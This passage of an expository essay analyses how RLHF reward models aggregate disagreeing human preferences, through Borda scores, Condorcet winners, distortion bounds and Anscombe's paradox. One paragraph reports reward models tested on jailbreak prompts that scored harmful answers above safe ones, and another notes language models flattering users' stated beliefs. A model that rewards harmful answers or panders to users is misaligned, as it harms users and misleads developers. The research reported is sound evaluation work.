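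Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Ford in 1957, but all of them assumed that the data followed the Bradley-Terry model. A 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues comes closest to the general statement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the theorem for hidden context. In their version, each P_yz is already an average over everything hidden from the reward model, so training settles disagreements between hidden contexts by Borda's rule. They also show that a response's Borda score is its percentile among the candidate responses in each context, averaged over contexts. The warning about blood thinners counts for so little because raising its benefit from 30 units to 300 would not change c's percentile for anyone.

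Borda's rule also rewards strategic answers. If the users who want a quick answer falsely claimed to prefer c to b, b's Borda score would fall from 0.70 to 0.425, and their favourite, a, would win.

A real reward model is a neural network that scores all responses with the same parameters, so it cannot give each response whatever score fits best. Training can therefore reverse even a unanimous preference, which averaging always preserves. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model linear in fixed features can score y above x when every annotator prefers x.

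Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for the effects of hidden context in Anthropic's mixed dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts. A model trained only on the helpfulness judgments did so for 52.4%, and one trained on both did so for 25.1%.

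Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that preferences differ across hidden contexts. In one version, ranking responses by the low end of the range instead of the middle cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. These figures describe the reward models' scores, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with those models.

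### Sampled rivals and majority labels

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with. In the headache example, b leads because it beats c easily. If c makes up less than one-ninth of the sampled responses, a has the highest score instead.

This is a practical problem because language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. If a developer samples ten versions of a, nine of b and one of c, a ranks first. Adding two more rewordings of c puts b ahead, although nobody's preferences have changed. The marginal tournament is unaffected because it does not depend on how often each pairing occurs.

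Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near neighbours. The correction needs a measure of how similar two responses are, so somebody still has to decide when two responses count as the same.

Some developers ask several annotators about each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that training on these labels follows Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win. This rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, so standard training on majority labels would agree with the marginal tournament whenever the tournament has a winner.

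This works only if the panels are large enough to find the true majority. With three annotators per pair, the majority picks a over b 57.5% of the time, and b still has the highest Borda score. In this example, a needs 19 annotators per pair to overtake b.

### Strength of preference

The marginal tournament and the Borda score both start from win probabilities, which are a poor measure of how strongly people prefer one response to another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference in their utility, meaning their benefit to the person choosing. A response with 3 more units of utility than its alternative has a 95.3% chance of being chosen, and one with 6 more units has a 99.8% chance, so doubling the strength of the preference adds less than five percentage points.

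Suppose a is ahead by 3 units of utility in 60% of contexts and behind by 6 units in the other 40%. Its averaged win probability is 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.002, or about 57%. Its average lead is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6, so b has the higher average utility. A reward model trained without the context estimates that a is ahead by about 0.3 units.

This can get arbitrarily bad if utilities are unbounded. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users prefer one option by one unit and the other 30% prefer the alternative by M units. The first option wins more than half of comparisons however large M is. The paper also shows, for a simplified model, that standard training weights each user by how unpredictable their choices are, so users with the firmest preferences count least. A user who chooses at random between two responses has a choice variance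 of 0.25, while one who picks the same response 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US federal aid for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out. Most users get a slightly better answer, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

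Average utility and majority choice agree under some conditions, such as symmetry, where people's utility gaps for each pair of responses are spread evenly on both sides of the average gap. Aouad and colleagues prove that the response with the higher average utility then wins more than half of comparisons. The marginal tournament therefore ranks responses by average utility and cannot contain a cycle. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit can still be biased, so they propose training on which response the majority prefers in each pair instead. In a test with simulated users modelled on real people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of pairs to 8%.

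Economists often assume symmetry, but this assumption rules out the most concerning cases here, where a few people have a lot at stake and many have a little, as in the grant example.

Training can miss the marginal winner even when it has the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which a is worth 10 units to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, b is worth 3 units to 90% and 1 unit to the rest, and c is worth 2 units to everyone. Response a beats each of the others with probability 0.6 and has the highest average utility, 6 units against 2.8 for b. But b has the higher Borda score, 0.65 against 0.60.

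### How much benefit a method can lose

No method can recover average utility from win probabilities alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half. In the second, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half. The win probability is 1/2 in both populations, but b has the higher average utility in the first and a has the higher average utility in the second.

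Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much this ignorance can reduce average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user picks x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). The constant η, which is the same for every user, sets how reliably choices follow utility. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. With a distortion of 2, users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

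If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this, and so does Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards them. Borda's rule, and therefore idealised RLHF, always does worse than this in some population, but never worse than the square of it.

| Chance that the strongest possible preference wins | η | Best guarantee for any method | Upper limit for Borda |
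|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The proof of the lower limit uses a population in which a small minority loves one special response and everyone else slightly prefers all the others. In the middle row of the table, 10.5% of users get a utility of 1 from the special response and 0 from the rest, while the other 89.5% get 0 from it and 0.05 from each of the rest. Every comparison comes out at 50%, so nothing in the data distinguishes the responses, even though the special one has an average utility of 0.105 and the others 0.045. The ratio between these averages is 2.3, but the loss is only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

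RLHF does worse when training must keep the policy close to the original model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve a popular response c that the original model almost never writes. The policy can't move far enough to produce c, so the choice is effectively between a and b. Most users get a little from a, and a tiny minority gets a lot from b. The scores of a and b mainly reflect how each does against c, where b's few firm supporters give it a slight edge. Training therefore favours b, and the distortion grows exponentially with η. The construction requires a large mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match.

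The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, which also fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The top-ranked language model may not be the best for users on average. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues prove that uneven sampling of pairs can make the distortion arbitrarily large.

These are all worst cases. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports a rare measurement based on human ratings. The study used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person for training, and held-out ratings to measure the benefit. Under Nash learning, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. Four coffees differ greatly from chatbot responses, and the stakes for each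 drinker are small, so larger losses elsewhere would not be surprising.

A policy with a distortion of 1 can also fall short of what is possible, because distortion compares it only with the best policy that treats everyone alike. Brodkey and colleagues give the example of two equally common types of user, each of whom gets a utility of 1 from a different response and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats both types alike gives an average utility of 0.5, while a system that could tell them apart would give 1.

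### Repeating the same comparison

More information per context would help. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how to rank AI models by average utility over all users and tasks when the same user compares the same two models on the same task several times.

Let p be the probability that a beats b in a particular context. From one comparison in each of many contexts, we can estimate only the average of p. Average utility depends on the average of log(p/(1 − p)), which can be negative even when the average of p is above 1/2, as in the earlier example with leads of 3 and 6 units. Single comparisons can't distinguish that population from one in which everybody picks a 57% of the time. But if each person chooses twice, a wins both times in 54% of contexts in the divided population and 33% in the uniform one.

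With d repeats, the probability of any particular sequence of results is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so the data can determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d. Since log(p/(1 − p)) isn't a polynomial, Aiyer and Shao can construct, for any d, two populations that agree on all those averages but rank the models differently. However, polynomials approximate the logarithm very closely as d grows, so the difference in average utility that can go undetected shrinks exponentially. If Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking must detect, the number of repeats must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ).

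That many repeats are also enough, because of the identity

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ_k (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Here p^k is the chance that a wins k times in a row, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that b does. Counting streaks gives estimates of both. Cutting the sum off after d terms leaves an error that shrinks exponentially with d. A more obvious method is to estimate the utility gap in each context and average the estimates, but the number of repeats this needs grows as 1/Δ². This method keeps each estimate within the allowed range, which pulls the estimates for the strongest preferences towards zero.

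The number of repetitions needed also depends on how strong preferences can be, so it can be large even though the logarithm grows slowly. In the example with leads of 3 and 6 units, b comes out ahead only when the sum has more than 50 terms.

Aiyer and Shao tested four methods on artificial populations and on one based on votes from Chatbot Arena. To build the Chatbot Arena population, they sorted prompts into 30 clusters, fitted Bradley-Terry scores for five language models within each cluster, and treated the clusters as contexts. They then asked how many repeats each method would need to rank all five models correctly, given unlimited contexts. They also searched for the cluster weights that would most distort the obvious method's results, while keeping every model's average utility the same and changing no weight by more than a factor of five.

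| Population | Repeats, obvious method | Repeats, three improved methods |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, weights from the data | 1 | 1 to 16 |
| Arena, most misleading weights | 96 | 4 to 16 |
| Artificial, Δ = 0.015, strong disagreement | 512 | 4 to 12 |
| Artificial, Δ = 0.002, strong disagreement | 24,576 | 12 to 16 |

With the weights found in the data, a single comparison per context was enough to rank these models correctly by average utility. This remained true when the researchers moved the weights 80% of the way towards the most misleading ones they could find. So averaged win probabilities gave the correct ranking unless the mix of prompts was close to that worst case.

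This is only mildly reassuring. The researchers set the models' average utilities at evenly spaced values from 0.49 to 0.51, and used the votes only to determine how each model's performance varied between clusters. Each cluster also pools many users, which hides any disagreement among them. They also set η to 1, so even when a preference is as strong as possible, the preferred option wins only 73% of the time. At that level the best guarantee on distortion is 1.08, which leaves little room for averaging to do harm.

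Repeats are also hard to collect. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and few of those users would have judged the same pair of answers twice. Anyone who did might remember their first choice, but the theory assumes that repeats are independent. Recovering the ranking can also require a very large number of contexts. With the most misleading Arena weights, the most accurate method recovered the full ranking in 60% of simulations that used 100,000 contexts and 32 repeats per context, a total of 3.2 million comparisons.

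Other kinds of data may be easier to get. Halpern and colleagues mention asking people to choose the best of three responses, and recording how long they take to decide, since a quick choice can indicate a strong preference.

### Comparing benefits between people

The discussion of average utility so far assumes that we can add one person's benefit to another's. Many economists have doubted this, and Lionel Robbins made the objection famous in the 1930s. We can learn how a person ranks the options from their choices, but no observation shows that one person's gain is larger than another's.

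The objection applies even with unlimited repeats, because a person's log-odds reflect both how much they stand to gain and how consistently they choose. In the example where a leads by 3 units in 60% of contexts and trails by 6 in the rest, suppose that b's supporters gain the same amount as a's supporters but choose twice as consistently for the same benefit. Then b's real lead in those contexts is 3 units, and the average gap becomes 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 in favour of a. Everyone's choices stay the same, but the better response changes from b to a. Gölz and colleagues, Brodkey and colleagues, and Aiyer and Shao all avoid the problem by giving everyone the same η and the same scale from 0 to 1, a substantial assumption that cannot be tested with comparison data.

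Aouad and colleagues defend average utility by citing the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Roughly, if individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Giving everyone's utility equal weight requires a common unit, and the objection is that we don't have one.

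A better reply is that rough comparisons are often enough. Suppose 80% of the college chatbot's users are well off. Mentioning Pell Grants is then better on average if a low-income student gains more than four times what a well-off student loses by reading an extra paragraph. We can accept that the gain is that large without a precise scale. The objection is much stronger when the stakes look similar on both sides, and a developer would be unwise to overrule a 57% majority because of a small difference in estimated utilities.

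The objection is also weaker when the contexts belong to the same person. Someone may want a blunt answer at work and a gentle one at home, and can say which matters more to them. People compare benefits like these whenever they make trade-offs in their own lives.

But giving more weight to strong preferences is risky. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could do harm. People also have a reason to exaggerate how strong their preferences are if they know that intensity counts.

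A developer who rejects all comparisons of benefit between people can still use the marginal tournament, because counting choices doesn't require a common unit. The developer can say that people would choose the winner over any rival more than half the time, but can't say that the winner helps them most.

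## Is the marginal winner a consensus?

The marginal Condorcet winner is a consensus in one sense, but nearly half the population may rank it last, and it may be nobody's favourite.

### Four meanings of consensus

| Meaning | Does a marginal Condorcet winner have to satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The same response wins in every context | No, though a response that wins in every context is always the marginal winner |
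| A majority of judgments favour the response over each rival | Yes, by definition |
| Few people object to the response | No, just under half of people may rank it last |
| People settle on the response after discussing it | No, annotators usually never meet |

In the headache example, the one-line answer is the marginal winner. 55% of users prefer it to each rival, but the other 45% rank it last. Nobody ranks the short paragraph last, and it has the highest Borda score. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the consensus or compromise response, the one that no group strongly objects to. The Borda winner tends to fit that description, but not always. If 70% of people rank three responses a, b, c and the other 30% rank them b, c, a, then a has the highest Borda score even though 30% rank it last.

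Comparisons can also miss a response that everyone finds tolerable. Suppose half of people rank the responses a, m, b and the other half b, m, a. Every comparison comes out at 50%, so neither the marginal tournament nor the Borda scores single out m, the only response that nobody ranks last. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person isn't enough to detect this kind of broad approval, but two are enough under fairly mild conditions. Even then, people who rank a response last may not object to it, since they may think all three are good. A developer who wants a response that few people object to would do better to ask people directly whether they could accept it.

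Comparisons are even further from measuring agreement reached through discussion. *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy* (Gilardone and Baujard, 2013) contrasts adding up fixed preferences with public reasoning, where people change their judgments as they learn from each other. In the headache example, people on blood thinners might tell the others why the warning matters to them. Many of the others might then accept the longer answer, since reading it takes them little effort. A 55% majority before this discussion is therefore weak evidence of what people would think afterwards.

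### The argument for the marginal winner

Only the majority meaning follows from the definition, so anyone who wants the marginal winner to speak for everybody has to explain why that kind of majority matters. The most plausible argument has four premises:

1. One answer must serve all contexts.
2. Every judgment sampled should count equally.
3. The answer that beats each rival on a majority of judgments has the best claim to be that one answer.
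4. The weighted average counts judgments in this way.

If all four are true, the marginal Condorcet winner has the best claim to be the single answer. Even that is less than most people mean by consensus, because an answer can have a better claim than its rivals while 45% of people oppose it.

### One answer for every context

Premise 1 is often true because a system can't treat two contexts differently if it can't distinguish between them. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that users know who they are and why they are asking, but a chatbot lacks this information unless somebody provides it.

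A single public standard also has advantages. If everyone gets the same answer, people can find out what others are told and criticise it together. Tailored answers make this harder and can turn into flattery. Language models already tend to bias their answers towards the user's stated beliefs. Most of us would want people on both sides of an argument to get the same facts.

Leibo and colleagues nevertheless reject the premise as a general goal. They argue that norms belong to particular communities and settings. For example, swearing is acceptable in an app for writing comedy but not in one for kindergarten teachers. They say a developer who looks for one standard to cover both will produce a "lowest common denominator" model, which satisfies no audience because it is designed for too many. They would prefer many systems, each adapted by its users.

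This seems right about swearing but less convincing as an account of which answers are good. Local norms can be terrible, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, giving the example of slavery, which people once considered appropriate. Communities also disagree internally. Nussbaum and Sen (1987), in *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions*, object to the common picture of Indian culture as essentially mystical, which leaves out its long traditions of scepticism, atheism, logic and mathematics. They argue that people can criticise a culture's values from within, using reasons that its own members have. A developer who trained a system on "Indian values" would therefore have to take sides in arguments among Indians.

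The per-context winner for India would itself be a marginal winner, based on the averaged preferences of everybody who lives there. Dividing people into smaller groups reduces disagreement within each group but rarely removes it.

Leibo and colleagues also keep a common layer in their proposal, in which the company that provides the underlying model remains responsible for basic safety and legal safeguards. So the dispute is over how much a single standard should cover. Premise 1 often fails where a system can observe the context and adapt to it. The other three premises matter most where the system can't or shouldn't adapt.

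### Counting every judgment equally

The simplest support for premise 2 is anonymity, the principle that the outcome should stay the same if two people swap opinions.

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights on individual utilities open, but he had a separate argument for making them equal, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains. He considered a person choosing for a whole society without knowing which of its members they will be. He held that a risk-neutral person in this position should assign the same probability to being each member, and so should give everyone's utility the same weight.

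From this position, P_ab is the chance of turning out to be someone who prefers a to b. Suppose that everyone gains the same amount s from getting the response they prefer instead of the other one. The expected gain from choosing a over b is then

s × P_ab − s × (1 − P_ab) = s(2P_ab − 1),

which is positive exactly when a beats b in the marginal tournament. Harsanyi's argument therefore supports the marginal winner if the stakes are the same for everyone.

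If the stakes differ, the same argument supports whichever response has the highest average benefit. In the headache example, a risk-neutral person who might turn out to be anyone would choose the full page, with its warning about blood thinners, even though it loses both its contests. A more cautious person would have even more reason to choose it. So anyone who relies on Harsanyi for premise 2 has a reason to doubt premise 3.

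### Answers to different questions

Equal counting makes sense only if the judgments are about the same thing. Non-basic judgments may not be, because the people who make them don't mean them to hold in every circumstance. (Sen's 1967 essay *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* draws the distinction between basic and non-basic judgments.) The parent who prefers the simple explanation of why the sky is blue is judging which answer suits a five-year-old, while the physics student who prefers the technical one, with the fourth power of the wavelength, is judging which answer suits an exam. Neither claims that their preferred answer would be better for the other's purpose. The 55% majority for the technical answer combines judgments on these two questions, and there may be no single question on which 55% of people agree.

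The distinction also affects whether people have anything to argue about. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, describes Sen's essay as an attempt to make room for reasons within the theory of R. M. Hare, a philosopher who thought that value judgments express commands. A. J. Ayer had concluded from a similar view that explaining why people respond well to some facts and badly to others is merely a job for sociologists. But if a judgment is non-basic, new facts can give someone a reason to change it. Someone who opposes a tax because it will hurt the poor should reconsider on learning that it won't. Sen added in a 1970 book that we can sometimes show that a judgment is non-basic, by finding a circumstance in which the person would give it up, but can never show that one is basic, because nobody can check every circumstance.

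A defender of averaging can reply that annotators are all answering the same question, which is what a system should say when it doesn't know who is asking. This is a good question, and annotators could answer it. Some may already do so, since Pitis and colleagues think annotators usually have a range of possible intentions in mind when they choose. But an annotator who imagines only one kind of user is answering a different question, and we can't tell from the recorded choice which question the annotator answered.

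Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example of how a majority can depend on the question asked. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories, most of them may say yes. The same people might say no if asked whether such a model would be good overall, considering the law and the interests of authors.

They also argue that annotators usually aren't reporting their own preferences. A developer asks them which response is more helpful, or less harmful, and they judge the responses by that standard. Leibo and colleagues similarly compare annotators to jurors, since a company can instruct them to apply its written rules and set aside their own opinions. This makes premise 2 easier to defend, because all the annotators are then answering the same question. But a majority of these jurors is evidence of what the rules require, not a consensus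 among users about what the rules should be.

Even on a shared question, counting everyone's judgment equally can be unfair to people whom the majority doesn't understand. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of annotators who mostly fail to notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images. A system trained on their majority judgments about harm would almost certainly cause harm. One alternative is to choose annotators from the groups most exposed to the harm, who often know more about it. Another is to give certain people a veto, such as letting copyright holders block the copying of their work. These proposals are reasonable, but somebody has to decide who is most affected, and people will disagree about that too.

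### Does beating every rival give the best claim?

Premise 3 has more support than it may seem. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, majority rule is the only method that always gives a result, treats voters alike, treats the options alike, and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. The marginal Condorcet winner beats each rival under this rule. It is also stable, because once a developer adopts it, no majority prefers any single alternative. If the developer adopted any other response, a majority would prefer the marginal winner.

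The marginal winner can also be a good compromise. The mixed feedback on a short story, which wins in neither context, is probably better for a writer we don't know than either blunt criticism or pure encouragement. But we can't tell from comparisons whether a compromise is good or merely bland.

Suppose people ask how to remove a red wine stain. A third of them have stained a cotton shirt, a third a wool carpet and a third a leather sofa. Detailed instructions for one material are worth 10 units to people who stained that material and nothing to everyone else. General advice to blot the stain and call a cleaner is worth 2 units to everyone. The general advice beats each set of instructions with probability 2/3, because two-thirds of people have stained something else. It is therefore the marginal Condorcet winner, although no group ranks it first and its average benefit is 2 units, compared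 with 3.3 for each set of instructions.

If the general advice were much better, worth 8 units, it would be an excellent compromise, but the results of all its contests would stay the same. Its Borda scores wouldn't change either, so they can't be used to distinguish a bland option from an excellent compromise any better than the tournament can. Halpern and colleagues report a related classic criticism of Borda's rule, that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

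A bland answer is sometimes the best one. If the wrong instructions would ruin whatever is stained, a loss of 20 units, each detailed answer has an average benefit of −10, and the vague advice is the best of the four. Leibo and colleagues similarly explain the corporate tone of many chatbots as the safe choice for a system that lacks information about its user. On this view, the blandness comes from missing context, so a different voting rule wouldn't fix it.

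### When most people lose on most questions

A system that follows the majority on each question can still leave most people dissatisfied overall. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this possibility in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). The table below adapts an example from *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025). Five colleagues share an AI assistant and vote on three features of its replies.

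| Person | Formal tone | Long replies | Safety warnings | Agrees with the majority on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Majority | yes, 3 to 2 | yes, 3 to 2 | yes, 3 to 2 | 9 of 15 |

Each feature wins its own vote, and the resulting assistant matches 60% of the judgments. But three of the five people voted against two of the three features. If they care equally about each feature, they would prefer an assistant with none of the features, which would beat the one with all three by 3 votes to 2.

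The assistant with no features isn't a consensus either. Adding the formal tone wins by 3 votes to 2, adding long replies wins again by the same margin, and adding warnings brings us back to the majority's assistant, so the four assistants form a cycle. Baharav and colleagues prove that, when everyone agrees on how important each question is, a package can be unbeaten only if it consists of majority answers. Here that package loses, so every possible assistant loses to some other one.

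A formal assistant that gives long replies without warnings matches 8 judgments instead of 9, but this small concession gives four of the five people what they want on two features out of three. Baharav and colleagues show that a weaker form of this compromise exists whenever people agree on how important each question is. Some package then follows the majority on questions that carry more than half of the total importance, and it doesn't lose to its own opposite. This guarantee fails if people care about different questions.

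Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that the paradox cannot occur if the majorities average at least three-quarters. If more than half of people disagree with the majority on more than half of the questions, then more than a quarter of all judgments go against the majority, so the average majority is below three-quarters. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) describes a more general version, which implies that if the average majority is M, the share of people who disagree with the majority on most questions is less than 2(1 − M).

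We can apply this roughly to real annotators, using the 65% agreement rate that Pitis and colleagues cite. If each annotator has fixed opinions, the average majority is between 65% and 77%. It is 77% if every question divides people in the same proportion, and 65% if people are unanimous on some questions and evenly split on the rest. Wagner's condition holds only near the top of that range. At the bottom, the general version allows up to 70% of people to lose on most questions. That figure is an upper bound, and careless clicks make disagreement look larger than it is.

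According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), the paradox also requires at least one pair of people who disagree on about 41% or more of the questions. The average pair of annotators in the example above disagrees on 35%, but this doesn't rule out the paradox, because some pairs may disagree on more than 41%.

Anscombe's paradox undermines the idea that a system built from marginal winners must please most of its users, though it doesn't refute premise 3 for a single question.

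### When there is no winner

Premise 3 does not apply when the marginal tournament has no Condorcet winner. In the three-context cycle where each response beats the next with probability 0.633, whichever response a developer chooses, 63% of judgments will favour one of the other two over it. The chosen response is therefore not a consensus in the majority sense or in any of the other senses.

One person's preferences can form a cycle. Leibo and colleagues describe someone choosing a holiday, where each comparison brings a different motive to mind. The wish to rest favours the beach over the mountains, the wish for adventure favours the mountains over a foreign city, and the wish to learn favours the city over the beach. We could find out what this person wants by asking what the holiday is for, but more comparisons of the same kind would only reproduce the cycle.

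### Judgments and the people who make them

Premise 4 holds only if the context weights match the sample. In the sky example, the technical answer averages 0.76 if 80% of the annotators judge as students would. If only half of the real users are students, weighting the contexts to match the users lowers the average to 0.55. But each annotator who judges as a parent would then counts four times as much as each who judges as a student would.

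The developer must choose between treating judgments equally and treating users equally. Harsanyi's argument is about the people a policy affects, so it supports treating users equally, and premise 2 should be about them. Who may decide the weights is a separate question. Standard training fails premise 4 for another reason, since it follows Borda scores instead of head-to-head majorities.

### A safe dose of a painkiller

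Whether averaging is defensible depends largely on why people disagree. Some may be mistaken, or they may differ in their circumstances, tastes or values. Most real disagreements have more than one of these causes, and the recorded choices look the same whatever the cause.

Suppose doctors and patients both ask how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. One response gives the correct limit, and the other gives a higher limit in a more reassuring tone. Anyone who prefers the second is making an error. Averaging can correct such errors, as Condorcet showed in his jury theorem. If each annotator independently picks the correct response 60% of the time, the majority of 101 annotators is right about 98% of the time.

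The same theorem implies that larger majorities do worse when annotators are wrong more often than right. Suppose that 10% of the annotators are doctors, who pick the correct response 95% of the time, and the rest are patients, who pick it only 40% of the time because the reassuring tone misleads them. On average, an annotator is right 45.5% of the time. A majority vote of 101 annotators is then right about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of 1,001 is almost never right. When people disagree because some of them are mistaken, averaging is defensible only among people who are likely to be right, so here the developer should ask the doctors.

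Now suppose that both responses are correct. The technical one explains how to adjust the dose for low body weight or liver disease, and the plain one gives the limit as a number of tablets. Doctors prefer the technical response and patients prefer the plain one because their circumstances differ, and neither group is mistaken. Gilardone and Baujard discuss a similar idea in Sen's work, that a judgment can depend on a person's position without being a matter of taste. The moon looks about as big as the sun to anyone on Earth, but not to someone elsewhere in space. Similarly, a patient who went to medical school might come to prefer the technical response.

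Doctors and patients may completely agree that doctors should get the technical answer and patients the plain one. Averaging would miss this consensus because it uses only the answer each group chose for itself.

If the system can't tell who is asking, it still has to choose an answer. The marginal winner is a reasonable choice when the stakes are similar for both groups, but here they aren't. A doctor who gets the plain answer has to look up the details elsewhere, while a patient who misreads the technical answer could take an overdose. The plain answer is the better default even if 60% of the people asking are doctors.

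### A greeting

A company's AI system writes emails to customers in two countries. In the first, which has 60% of the customers, 90% want to be addressed by first name. In the second, only 10% do, and the rest expect a title and surname. First names win the marginal tournament with 58% support (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58).

This average is a poor guide to good manners, because politeness depends on local conventions. Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and they stress that much of what counts as appropriate is arbitrary. The first country's larger size doesn't make first names more correct. As with the dose, nearly everyone could agree to a rule that follows the convention in the customer's own country.

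If the company doesn't know the country, it should consider how much each mistake matters. A title may seem stiff to the 58% who prefer first names, while a first name may seem rude to the other 42%. The formal greeting is the better default if rudeness bothers people more than about 1.4 times as much as stiffness does.

Within one country, some customers would rather read "Hello" and others "Hi". This difference in taste is the easiest case for averaging, because nobody is mistaken, very little is at stake, and the company needs a default. If 55% prefer "Hello", that is reason enough to use it, but it is more accurate to call "Hello" the popular choice than the consensus.

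### A moral question

People ask an AI system whether it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. Suppose that everyone accepts that it is wrong if factory farming causes great suffering and if causing great suffering for the sake of taste is wrong, and not otherwise. Three equally large groups hold these views:

| Group | Factory farming causes great suffering | Causing great suffering for taste is wrong | Eating factory-farmed meat is wrong |
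|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A system that follows the majority on each point accepts both reasons but rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a combination of views that no group holds. Baharav and colleagues mention this problem by its usual name, the discursive dilemma. It can arise with only three people and three linked questions.

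The table also separates two kinds of disagreement. Groups 1 and 3 share a moral principle but disagree about a fact. In Sen's terms, group 3's verdict on eating meat is non-basic, so evidence about farm conditions could change it. An average taken before people discuss that evidence mostly measures what they know. If the evidence persuaded group 3, two-thirds of people would think eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, reversing the majority without anyone changing their values.

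Groups 1 and 2 agree about the fact but disagree about the principle. If their judgments are basic, more information won't resolve the disagreement. The majority view then shows which side is larger, but not that the smaller side is mistaken or has any reason to accept the result.

Sometimes a society has to decide anyway, and a majority vote is a fair way to do it. Leibo and colleagues argue that societies can function despite deep disagreement if those who lose a decision still regard the system as legitimate. Voters may agree on the procedure while disagreeing about the outcome. But a legislature has to pass one law on farming, while a chatbot can usually discuss the question without settling it. The chatbot's users have also rarely agreed to be bound by a vote among annotators.

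Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the people affected deal with conflicts of values by negotiating standards for each role that AI systems play, such as a general assistant or a self-driving car. People who disagree about whether eating meat is moral might still agree that an assistant should state the facts accurately and shouldn't insult either side.

Negotiations may fail, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers could use standards that people would hypothetically agree to, and that where a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can have its own. They also expect people to agree more easily on standards than on a single scale for comparing everybody's preferences. Hypothetical agreement is the weak point, because somebody has to guess what people would accept, and a developer may guess whatever suits the company. Comparisons from real people are at least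 some check on this.

Negotiated standards don't make averaging unnecessary either. Two annotators can both accept that an assistant should be fair to each side and still disagree about which of two responses is fairer. Averaging their judgments is defensible if they understand the standard and are more often right than wrong about it. The result is an estimate of which response better meets the standard, and any consensus is the earlier agreement to adopt that standard.

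## Answering each context separately

The argument for the marginal winner assumes that one answer must serve every context. A system that can tell contexts apart can answer each one differently. It can give a student a technical explanation of why the sky is blue and a parent a simple one, without letting one's preference override the other's.

### What seeing the context is worth

Let v(y, c) be the value of response y in context c, such as the chance that it satisfies the user, and let q_c be the context weights as before. A system that always gives the same response z achieves an average of Σ_c q_c v(z, c). A system that sees the context can pick the best response each time, and in every context the best response is at least as good as z:

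max_y v(y, c) ≥ v(z, c)

Multiplying both sides by q_c and adding up the contexts gives

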